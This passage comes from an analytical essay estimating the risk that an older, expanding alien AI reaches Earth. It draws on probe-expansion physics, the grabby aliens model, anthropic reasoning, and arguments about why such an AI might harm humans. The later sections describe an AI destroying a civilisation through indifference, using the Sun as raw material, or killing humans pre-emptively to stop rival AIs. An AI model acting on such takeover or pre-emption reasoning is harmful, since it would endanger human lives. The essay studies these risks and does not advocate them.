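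Nobody has built anything like a 30-gram replicator, so Armstrong and Sandberg repeat the calculation for one of 500 tonnes, the size of a fusion-powered design from 1980 that was meant to copy itself in 500 years. Collecting the energy then takes between about 940 and 11,400 years, which is a very short time for an AI that may be a billion years old. The antimatter case also assumes that half the energy used to make antimatter ends up in it, which is far better than any accelerator achieves. If the process were a million times less efficient, this step would take about 37 years instead of 20 minutes. Errors of this size do not change the conclusion that an AI with a star's energy would have enough to expand, but it remains uncertain whether the machines would work.

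### Limits on speed and reach

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points of their design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as much dust, R would rise to about 700 trillion. They say that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, but their formula is more forgiving than that. A galaxy a tenth as far away would still need only 31 probes, and a few million galaxies are that close.

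The formula also assumes that each probe can travel folded to a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is plausible for a 5-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne fission probe, which is nearly all uranium, would have to be a rod about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would need a shield against dust, or many more copies. Space inside a galaxy is dustier, and the paper concedes that probes may have to start from staging posts several thousand light years outside the Milky Way.

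Braking is similarly sensitive to the assumptions. If the fission reaction were half as efficient as assumed, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to more than 9,000. The estimate may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field and so save most of the fuel.

The time needed for copying slows expansion a lot if settlers hop between neighbouring stars, but hardly matters if a probe flies for millions of years and copies itself two or three times. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers ships that fly at a tenth of light speed and stop at each star for a few decades, about as long as the flight itself. The outer edge of the occupied region then advances at only 5% of light speed. Wiley cites estimates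 of 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes to fill the galaxy.

Near the speed of light, going slightly faster takes much more energy. A kilogram at 99% of the speed of light has 39 times as much kinetic energy as one at 50%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, describe a wave of replicating probes moving at nearly light speed, but they list energy, collisions, braking and copying among the reasons it might be noticeably slower.

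Under known physics, the expansion of space limits how far any probe can reach. Distant galaxies are moving away at an increasing rate, and a probe sent today will never catch those beyond a certain distance. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach the 4.1 billion galaxies in the table, which are only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. At half of light speed, the share is below 0.1%. Each year of delay reduces the number of galaxies within reach, which gives a patient AI with unlimited goals a reason to launch early. Expansion also makes braking easier, because a probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, and one that travels far enough has much less speed to shed on arrival.

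An AI travelling at only a tenth of light speed could still reach about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way within a billion years, according to *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022).

### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković is that old civilisations are inactive because computing will take far less energy later. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer.) Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Most steps of a computation can in principle be done without erasing anything, but error correction cannot. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its final value of less than 10^-29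 degrees. A unit of energy saved until then would allow about 10^30 times as many erasures as it would now. The mass of the Earth, used as fuel at that time, would support more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

An AI whose goals consist of computing might therefore do almost nothing now, but the hypothesis assumes that it has already expanded. A civilisation that went dormant at its home star would leave the rest of the universe open to others, and the empty sky would remain unexplained. It would also risk losing its resources while dormant, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard.

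Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics of the hypothesis. Computing produces entropy, roughly disorder, which has to go somewhere. The hypothesis assumes that it goes into the background radiation, but it could go elsewhere. An AI with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the colder object. This works until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, so an AI can compute now without giving up anything it could gain later.

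They argue that a civilisation benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to take more, because even inert matter can trap some of today's radiation for later use. They warn that their model is crude, and that a limit on how much heat the background radiation can absorb might undermine both sides' arguments. An AI that accepted either argument would begin by occupying as much space as it could, so the dispute matters less for expansion than it seems to.

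### Settlement that leaves gaps

An AI could also expand and still miss the Earth. Geoffrey Landis showed how in 1998 with a model from percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network with blocked points. As Wiley describes it, each new colony has a one in three chance of founding others, and each star has about five neighbours within range. If the chance is below a critical value, expansion always stops, because the colonies that would found more end up surrounded by colonies that won't. Above that value, expansion can go on forever, but it leaves some pockets unvisited, and the Earth might be in one.

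Wiley reran the model with two changes. In one, colonies eventually die, which opens gaps in the shell and lets the trapped colonies out. In the other, a colony can reverse its decision about whether to expand. If there is any chance of a reversal, settlers eventually reach every star in the simulation. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) adds that a probe would send out more than five copies, and that colonies in contact with one another would notice an unexplored region and send more.

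More detailed models do not settle the matter. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) reports that some versions of the model have no voids, while others have voids up to thirty light years across. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) finds that a settlement front, once it forms, crosses the galaxy in less than the galaxy's present age, but some worlds can remain empty afterwards. Suitable systems that happen to be close together keep resettling one another, and large unsettled regions may surround them. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) describes a 1986 argument by Ostriker and Turner that competition could also leave parts of the galaxy unoccupied for long periods, because civilisations slow one another down where they meet.

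These models are more convincing for living settlers than for an AI. Landis's model needs colonies that make different choices. If an AI copies its goals exactly, all its colonies expand and none blocks the others. If the goals drift, some of the colonies that stopped will start again, as in Wiley's second version. Voids can still last if colonies die faster than others replace them, so the models' results depend on how long the machines survive. The models also assume that settlers travel in short hops, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets.

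Two other proposals describe ways expansion could stop itself. Chyba and Hand suggest that some probes would mutate into predators that eat the rest. Wiley answers that predators can't overtake probes already fleeing outward at full speed, so predators could protect part of the galaxy but would rarely stop the whole front. McInnes argues that a population growing by 1% a year must outgrow its territory, because its numbers rise exponentially while the volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed rises only with the cube of time. Even if they could travel at up to light speed, settlers from Earth would run out of room after 8,000 years, at a distance of 300 light years, and might then collapse. This is a problem only for a civilisation that can't limit its numbers, and an AI could presumably decide how many copies to make.

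### Staying at home to watch, or to avoid others

Michael Lampton proposes instead that an advanced civilisation wants information more than territory, and can get it by remote sensing rather than travel. This argument fits a curious AI with few other wants. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), however, argues that civilisations more than a few thousand years old would travel, because only a visit can settle whether anyone lives on a distant planet.

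Lane shares Lampton's emphasis on information but doubts that telescopes are enough, since even a very advanced civilisation could not see a planet in detail from many light years away. In his scenario, the civilisation founds few colonies but sends probes through the galaxy to observe in secret. Fifty initial probes, each able to launch ten more, could cover the disc in three rounds of copying. This would take about 5 million years at an average of 1% of light speed. Lane's case against colonisation is one of the more thorough, yet it still has machines going almost everywhere, which is all that premise X requires.

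Gale and colleagues have suggested that AIs may avoid one another, and Lane's discussion of security gives some reasons why they might. Finding one colony could reveal the location of the rest, so an empire of a hundred planets would be a hundred times easier to discover than a single planet. Colonies thousands of light years apart would also diverge from their founder and might become its enemies. An AI concerned about these risks may prefer to stay small and hidden.

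The same fear can instead lead an AI to expand, since a rival that expands first will have more resources. The better policy depends on whether being seen or being outgrown is the greater danger, and quiet expansion might avoid both. Even if AIs keep away from one another, that would do little to protect a humanity that never builds superintelligence, because there would be no human-built AI for them to avoid.

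### Whether one expander is enough

The standard objection to arguments that civilisations would choose not to expand is that a single exception defeats them. *Exploration of M31* lists four possible reasons why nobody has colonised our surroundings: civilisations are very rare, something physical prevents colonisation, everyone lacks interest, or everyone self-destructs. The objection is strongest against universal lack of interest. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half of light speed could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If each galaxy had produced just one civilisation able to launch them, and each had decided independently, an even chance that none launched would require each to have had less than about a one in 3.7 million chance of expanding. A faction could also be enough to launch probes, even if most of its civilisation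 opposed it.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, for fear that a faulty copy might consume the galaxy. Their argument fails because, even if the fear were justified, all the unwise civilisations would have to share it. Wiley also considers the fear exaggerated, since filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, and a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without cancer.

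The reply does not work against a cause that applies to every species. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible limits on automation, on accelerating large objects and on how long machines can last. They object that such a limit would have to hold for every technology that any species invents, but a law of nature would do that. The limit on how long machines can last is the hardest to dismiss, because an AI's probes must still work after millions or billions of years, and the longest-running spacecraft have worked for about half a century. If the limit ruled out only journeys between galaxies, an AI could still fill its own galaxy, but only an AI in the Milky Way could threaten Earth.

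The reply also fails against the explanation that an earlier power polices the region. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a sleeping civilisation might forbid younger ones to launch self-replicating probes, to protect the resources it is saving. Everyone in its territory would then behave alike without having to agree. Armstrong and Sandberg add that one decision, made before the first launch and fixed in every probe, could keep the policy the same across millions of galaxies. However, this power must have expanded, and if the Earth is inside its territory, its machines have already arrived. Anyone who explains the empty sky this way has granted the first three premises of the argument and has to rely on the older AI being willing to leave humans alone.

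## How far away it would be and when it could arrive

If an older AI is expanding and has not reached the Earth, it must have started too far away or too recently to have arrived. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how far away and how recently such expansions began. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. The definition covers a biological species, an AI that serves one, and an AI that has outlived its makers.

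Hanson and colleagues' model has three parameters: a number n that determines how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time, a constant that determines how often such civilisations appear, and the speed at which they all expand. They estimate n from the Earth's history, the constant from how early humanity appeared, and the speed from the fact that we see no such civilisations in the sky.

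### Hard steps and the power law

On the way from dead matter to a civilisation, some steps may be so improbable that each would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one of them. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out what such "hard steps" imply. If a step takes a years on average and a planet has only T years, with T much smaller than a, the chance of completing the step in time is about T/a. If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

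T^n ÷ (n! × a1 × a2 × ... × an)

The average times a1 to an are unknown and could make this chance extremely small, but they don't affect how the chance depends on T. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2^6 = 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. Medical researchers use the same model for cancer, where a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations. Any one cell will almost certainly never get them all, but a body has some 30 trillion cells, so about 40% of people get cancer.

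Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the average time between steps. In their model, on the few planets where all the steps happen in time, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, no matter how difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. The Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, and complex life has about 1.1 billion of those left. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and the same calculation with 0.4 gives n = 12.5. From these two durations on one planet, they settle on 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible, which is a wide range for an exponent.

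They then assume the same law holds for larger regions, so the chance that a grabby civilisation has appeared in a given galaxy grows as t^n, where t is the time since the Big Bang.

### Humanity's early date

If n, the number of hard steps, is around 6, nearly all civilisations should arise long after today. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some around two thousand times longer, and a planet that stayed habitable for ten times as long as Earth would be a million times as likely to complete six hard steps. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

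The grabby civilisations model explains why humanity appeared so early by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilisations are going to fill the universe within the next few billion years, a new species can find itself in unoccupied space only if it arises before then.

Hanson and colleagues fit the constant by treating today as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin. Humanity is then equally likely to come anywhere in the order of appearance, from first to last, which fixes the constant to within about a factor of two. The date counts as evidence even if humans never expand, so the estimate can also be used if humanity never builds superintelligence. Hanson and colleagues compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high one could jump, without actually jumping.

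### Distance, occupied space and time to meeting

The fitted model implies that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The 500 million years that Naudé cites is within this range.

The number of galaxies per civilisation also gives a rough distance between civilisations. Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years on each side. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way counts as about a thousand average ones. A territory of 100,000 galaxies would be about 370 million light years across, and one of 30 million galaxies about 2.5 billion. Neighbouring civilisations would have started roughly that far apart. The nearest expansion front would be closer than its starting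 point, since it has been moving since then.

Two of their scenarios show how much the waiting time depends on the parameters:

| Chance of having met another civilisation | Half of light speed, n = 6 | Three quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | within 19 million years | within 6 million years |
| 25% | within 490 million years | within 190 million years |
| 75% | within 2.2 billion years | within 880 million years |

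These times assume that humanity's descendants expand at the same speed as the older AI, so the two fronts meet halfway. If humans don't expand, the AI's front must cover the whole distance, which takes about twice as long. The range of 200 million to 2 billion years then becomes roughly 400 million to 4 billion. A humanity without AI that slowly spread to other stars would meet the front after an intermediate time.

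An older AI that stayed at home could be much closer than this, but the model implies that one in the Milky Way is unlikely. Suppose grabby civilisations develop out of quiet ones, which don't expand or can't be seen. With n = 6, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years each, the ratio must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active here now. For a machine that kept running for billions of years, the lower ratio would be enough. But even then, fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 would go on to expand, which is hard to reconcile with the view that almost any AI would have reasons to expand.

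### Why a fast front is hard to see

Others could hold almost half of the universe without astronomers seeing any of it, because of a selection effect. Suppose a civilisation began to expand t years ago at speed v. Light from its beginning has travelled ct in every direction, where c is the speed of light, and the civilisation's front has travelled vt. Only observers between the front and the edge of the light can see the civilisation without being inside it. That region is a fraction 1 − (v/c)^3 of the volume the light has reached.

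A civilisation expanding at half of light speed has not yet reached 87.5% of the volume of space from which it is visible. At 99% of light speed, that share is 3%. The civilisation already holds the other 97%, and new species no longer arise there independently. If civilisations expand this fast, most species that arise will see an empty sky, even if much of the universe is occupied.

Humans see no regions of space occupied by grabby civilisations, and Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate how fast such civilisations expand. If they expanded slowly, most newcomers would see occupied regions, which would typically look much larger than the full Moon. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the observation badly, especially if n is high. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed.

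The same geometry determines how much warning humans would get. Light from a civilisation at distance D arrives after D/c, and its front arrives after D/v, so

warning time = D × (1/v − 1/c)

This ignores the expansion of the universe. For a civilisation that starts a billion light years away, the numbers are:

| Speed of the front | Share of the lit volume that is still free | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
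| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 27% | 111 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1 million years |

Turchin and Denkenberger write that humans could not observe a wave at nearly light speed much before it arrives. That is true as a proportion of the journey, because a front at 99% of light speed has already covered 99% of the distance when its first light gets here. But the last 1% of a billion light years still takes ten million years, which is far longer than our species has existed. For humans to get less than a century of warning from that distance, the front would have to be within about one part in ten million of the speed of light. The fastest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design travel at 99%. (A radio message gives no warning at all, since it is itself the first light.)

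However, the formula assumes that astronomers could see the civilisation as soon as it began to expand. S. Jay Olson, whose earlier model Hanson and colleagues simplified, assumes in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) that observable changes begin a fixed time after the front has passed. This delay shortens the warning time by the same amount. If a civilisation expanding at 99% of light speed took ten million years to make a galaxy look different, humans a billion light years from its origin would lose almost all of their warning time.

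### From arrival times to yearly risk

As with Soares's 80%, a risk that is tiny in any one century can add up to a likely arrival over billions of years. With an illustrative constant hazard rate of one in a billion per year, the cumulative risk is:

| Period | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| A century | 1 in 10 million |
| A million years | 0.1% |
| 100 million years | 9.5% |
| A billion years | 63% |
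| 1.6 billion years | 80% |

The grabby aliens model gives a similar rate, though one that rises with time. Let X be the average number of fronts that would have reached a given place by now. The chance that none has is e^(−X), so if civilisations hold 45% of space, X is about 0.6. With n = 6 and the approximation Hanson and colleagues mostly use for the universe's expansion, X grows as the seventh power of the universe's age. Six of those powers come from the rising chance of new civilisations, and the seventh from the growing volume that their fronts have had time to cross. The hazard rate today is then 7 × 0.6 ÷ 13.8 billion years, or about 3 in 10 billion per year, which is one in 33 million per century.

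On the same assumptions, a front has an 80% chance of reaching the Earth within the next 2.8 billion years. But the Earth will stay habitable for complex life for only about 1.1 billion years, and the chance of an arrival in that time is about 35%. So even if the model is right, the brightening Sun would probably make the Earth uninhabitable before the aliens arrived, and humans would have to survive elsewhere to meet them.

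Both of these are averages over places that may or may not have an expanding civilisation in view. We see none, which lowers the near-term risk a great deal. If we would notice an expanding civilisation from its start, then any front is at least a full warning time away. A front at 99% of light speed could arrive within the next century only if it started less than 9,900 light years from here. Even from the nearby Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, such a front would arrive 25,000 years after its light. The remaining risk this century comes from civilisations that are hard to see, that travel at almost exactly the speed of light, or that started inside our own galaxy.

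Turchin and Denkenberger had made a simpler estimate in 2018. They assume that civilisations are typically a billion light years apart, that the front moves at half the speed of light, and that humanity will be vulnerable for another 1,000 years, until it can use the whole energy output of a star. They put the chance of a front arriving in that period at 2 in a million. But at that speed a front takes two billion years to cross a billion light years, and if it is equally likely to arrive at any point in that time, the chance is only 0.5 in a million. They don't show their calculation, but multiplying the distance by 0.5 instead of dividing would produce their figure, because the crossing would then take 500 million years.

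They also put the chance that biological aliens arrive this century at about 1 in 40 million, reasoning that an arrival could have happened at any time in the Earth's history. The arithmetic is correct here, since 40 million centuries are four billion years. Their other estimate, once corrected, comes to 1 in 20 million per century, only twice as high, whereas the published version would be 1 in 5 million.

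These figures are close to the one from the grabby aliens model, but that gives them little extra support. Each calculation spreads one arrival over a few billion years, so the results could hardly differ by much. All the calculations also assume that an expanding civilisation exists, and the more doubtful that is, the lower the figures should be.

### Whether surviving so far shows that the rate is low

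Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years without anything from outside destroying it, but we can't conclude from this that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explain why in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed before they evolved. Even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would all find that their own planet had long been spared. The catastrophes they list include a hostile race of robots colonising space, asteroids, black holes and the decay of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light.

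Tegmark and Bostrom propose using the date when the Earth formed as evidence, because this selection effect doesn't distort it. Suppose catastrophes strike at a constant rate, on average once every τ years. The chance that a region remains unharmed until time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ were small, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would survive long enough to produce later ones. But the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late among habitable planets. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that this rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

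Tegmark and Bostrom's "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" concludes that nothing from outside is likely to destroy life on Earth in the next billion years. Its upper bound of one such catastrophe per billion years doesn't support that conclusion, because at that rate the chance of at least one in the next billion years is 63%. The bound does limit the risk for the next century to about one in ten million, but it is compatible with an older AI probably arriving eventually.

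The physicist Adrian Kent rejects the bound altogether. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he points out that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. Tegmark and Bostrom's formula would be right only if a catastrophe could also sterilise a planet before it had formed, which an asteroid can't do. Kent thinks that colonising robots would also be more likely to target existing planets than to wait a long time for new ones that might form.

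His objection is correct for asteroids and supernovae, but I would not extend it to every kind of older AI.

An AI that permanently occupies a region stops new species from arising there, even on planets that haven't formed yet. In this way it resembles vacuum decay, for which Tegmark and Bostrom's formula makes more sense.

Assuming a constant rate is a bigger problem, because in the grabby aliens model the rate was much lower in the past. With the numbers above, civilisations held less than 4% of space when the Earth formed, and a place that was free then had a 57% chance of still being free today. So even without any selection effect, our survival would be weak evidence against the model.

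### How the answer depends on reasoning from one's own existence

Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a typical civilisation. Tristan Cook rebuilt their model to try other rules for reasoning from one's own existence. He began with a wide range of assumptions about how hard it is for life to arise, similar to the range in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. He then accounted for when humanity appeared, how long the Earth has been and will remain habitable, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations.

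Under the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours theories with more observers in our position, Cook finds a less than 0.1% chance that humans are alone in the observable universe, and finds it almost certain that grabby civilisations will exist in the part of the universe humans could affect. The main alternative is the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group. If that group is everyone in civilisations like ours, Cook puts the chance that humans are alone at 89% on his middle set of starting assumptions, 68% on his most optimistic and 95% on his most pessimistic.

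Depending on the choice of rule, the same observations therefore imply either that others almost certainly exist or that we are probably alone. The choice makes less difference to the near-term risk. In one of the worlds that the Self-Indication Assumption favours, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it. Even there, the chance that light from any of them first reaches the Earth in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million. A civilisation's expanding front can only arrive after its light, so the chance that one arrives in that time is lower still.

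Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the Self-Sampling Assumption, yet they expect many grabby civilisations. Cook thinks they get this result by changing the group they compare humans with halfway through their argument. To infer n from the 1.1 billion years that the Earth has left, they compare humans with observers on planets that stay habitable about as long as the Earth. They then call humans early compared with all civilisations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

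Cook argues that neither group supports both steps of the argument. Among observers on short-lived planets, several hard steps fit the evidence well, but humans are not especially early, because such planets will all be gone within about 50 billion years. Among all civilisations, humans would be very unusual if n were high and long-lived planets were habitable. Cook concludes that we should then doubt that combination, and that a deadline set by aliens does not offset enough of the improbability to rescue it. After Hanson replied, Cook accepted that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps is a separate reason to expect several hard ones, but stood by the objection.

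Even under the Self-Sampling Assumption, Cook's result depends on what is known about planets. If planets around long-lived stars can certainly support advanced life, humans are early, and a deadline becomes a better explanation for this. When Cook restricts the model to long planet lifetimes, the chance that humans are alone falls to about 58%.

### Doubts about dim stars

Whether humans are early thus depends heavily on M-dwarfs, which make up about three quarters of all stars and last much longer than the Sun. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) notes that if M-dwarfs were good places for observers, it would be surprising that humans live around a different kind of star and in the first 0.1% of the roughly ten trillion years in which stars will shine. One explanation he considers is that stars below some mass never produce observers. Another is that planets stop being suitable long before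 their stars die, for instance because their geology becomes inactive.

Kipping simulated the births and deaths of a million stars and counted how many could host observers at each time. He then compared how well different assumptions predict an observer who lives today around a star like the Sun. The evidence favours a limit on stellar mass or on how long planets stay suitable, rather than luck, by a factor of about 1,600. The time limit alone can't explain the facts well, so low-mass stars have to be ruled out to some extent. When both limits can vary, he finds with 95% confidence that stars below 0.45 times the Sun's mass do not produce observers, which excludes about three quarters of all stars.

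This weakens the case for a deadline but doesn't remove it. By the formula Kipping uses for stellar lifetimes, a star with 0.45 times the Sun's mass still lasts about 120 billion years. If planets around such stars remained habitable throughout, and n were 6, humans would still look early. If planets stay suitable for only 10 billion years, as some geological estimates suggest, Hanson and colleagues' own calculation puts humanity in the earliest 10.6% of civilisations. If the true figure is close to 10.6%, our earliness is too mild a coincidence to need aliens as an explanation. A deadline also explains only why humans live early, not why they live around a star like the Sun when M-dwarfs are already the most common stars.

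Hanson and colleagues anticipated doubts about M-dwarfs. They argue that the usual reasons for ruling these stars out, such as flares or planets that always keep the same side towards the star, assume that advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems matter less. Kipping's argument doesn't depend on any such mechanism, but it treats humans as typical observers, and Cook shows that the results of this kind of reasoning depend heavily on the choice of rule.

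### Doubts about hard steps and the half-full universe

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) has since criticized that idea. It proposes that humans took so long to evolve because the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for them and for some of their ancestors, such as the first animals, and changed only at the slow pace of geology. On this account, humans appeared once the environment could support a species like them, and no step along the way had to be improbable.

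If this is right, we can infer from the 1.1 billion years that the Earth has left when that window falls in the planet's lifetime, but not the value of n. The steep power law loses its main support, and so does the claim that humans are extraordinarily early. The effect on the risk from an older AI is less clear. Without hard steps, civilisations like ours would be more common than Hanson and colleagues suppose, which would make older AIs more likely. But the empty sky would then imply that a smaller fraction of them expand.

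Some models of expanding civilisations do not use hard steps. Olson bases the rate at which civilisations appear on a more detailed account of when life could arise, and he can choose the parameters so that humanity arrives at an average time. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes only that expansion starts at a constant rate per galaxy, after some earliest date, and proceeds at a constant speed. To set a cautious earliest date, he starts with the rocky planets that existed 11 billion years ago and allows the 4.5 billion years that the Earth needed to produce humans, so the first expansion could have begun 6.5 billion years ago.

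Kipping describes a fine-tuning problem for any claim that the universe is now about half full. In his model, the occupied share is 1 − e^(−X), where X is proportional to the rate at which new expansions start. An increase of less than 500-fold in that rate takes the share from 1% to 99%. The rate at which life begins is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the universe were half full today. It would be much more natural for it to be almost empty or already full, and humans would not be here if it were full.

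Hanson and colleagues assume that today is a typical date for a grabby civilisation to appear. Such dates cluster around the time when the universe fills up, so it would be no coincidence that we live near that time. Without the assumption about today's date, the distances and dates in their model do not follow. A universe with no other expanding civilisation would look the same from Earth as the one they model.

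They acknowledge that the power law is a poor approximation if humanity is among the earliest civilisations, so their estimates of longer waiting times and larger territories are less reliable in that case. They also acknowledge assuming that all civilisations expand at the same speed and that none of them dies out, because the available data could not determine any more parameters.

The speed estimate assumes that occupied space looks different from empty space. If expansion is as quiet as Ivliev expects, the model mainly constrains the number of such civilisations. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be subtle, in which case the speed could be lower. They suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky between occupied and empty regions. Until someone has done such a search, the warning times calculated above apply only to an older AI that is conspicuous,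 and a quiet one could arrive without warning even if it moved slowly.

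## What it would do to a civilisation it reached

An older AI could kill everyone in the Solar System out of indifference, by using the Sun and planets as raw material. It could also do so to stop humans from ever building a rival, or out of hostility. The argument for extinction risk does not require hostility, which would be hard to explain in a machine from another galaxy that has no history with humans.

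People who fear hostile aliens usually reason from human history. Naudé quotes the scientist Jared Diamond, who warns that extraterrestrials might conquer, enslave or dissect humans, as humans have done to unfamiliar peoples and to apes. Even in these examples, people mostly wanted land, labour or specimens and didn't care enough about the harm they did to get them.

### Raw material and possible rivals

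In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about AI built on Earth, Soares explains how an AI could kill us through indifference. He starts with the energy stored in living things, and says from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Even so, the whole biosphere would hold less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second, so that energy would be no reason to cross space.

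Soares argues that an indifferent machine can take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each gives more energy than it takes to collect. It can also kill living things without touching them. If it surrounds the Sun with collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for launching probes, the Earth freezes unless the machine deliberately lets some light through.

His other reason is pre-emption. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a problem for the first. This applies less to a humanity without AI, but even a machine that believed everyone now alive opposed building AI would have to predict what their descendants would do over millions of years.

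### Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

An AI can be indifferent to humans only if great intelligence doesn't make it care about them. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at working out what is true and which actions have which results. A machine could know exactly what makes people suffer and how to prevent it without wanting to prevent it, just as a good con artist can understand his victims' feelings without caring about them.

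Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who understood enough would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, mentions a related view, that sufficiently enlightened individuals come to want the same things. He adds that advanced societies might also develop shared values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. He does not think continuing disagreement among human societies is strong evidence against this, because their technology is about to change so much.

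Bostrom also suggests that nearly all failures to align AI, on any planet, might produce AIs with similar goals. The orthogonality thesis could then be true but of little use for understanding real AIs, which would have only a few of the possible goals. This wouldn't necessarily be good for humans, because older AIs that all wanted the same thing might get along with one another and still have no use for anyone else.

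A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a more hopeful reason to doubt that indifference is typical. An AI's final goals may come from earlier minds, biological or artificial, with messy values picked up from a culture. Such minds might respect the boundaries of others who already exist, and might refuse to give a successor goals that ignore those boundaries. The commenter notes that this respect would protect octopus people as well as humans, which matters here because an alien AI would have had no chance to learn to care about humans in particular.

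The orthogonality thesis therefore only partly supports premise D. It implies that an older AI could be indifferent, but does not establish how likely this is.

### Two games in a dark forest

The best-known argument for pre-emption is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. In the novel, each civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through a forest, who shoots anyone he finds because he can't tell who is dangerous. Naudé gives two premises for the hypothesis. The first, the "suspicion chain", is that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions, and the distances make it hard to ask. The second, the "technology explosion", is that a civilisation that is harmless today may soon become the stronger one.

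Lane gives the example of a civilisation 100 light years away that picks up human signals from the 2020s. It can't know whether humans have become dangerous in the century since the signals were sent, or will become dangerous before it can respond. AI adds to this uncertainty because it could greatly speed up technological progress.

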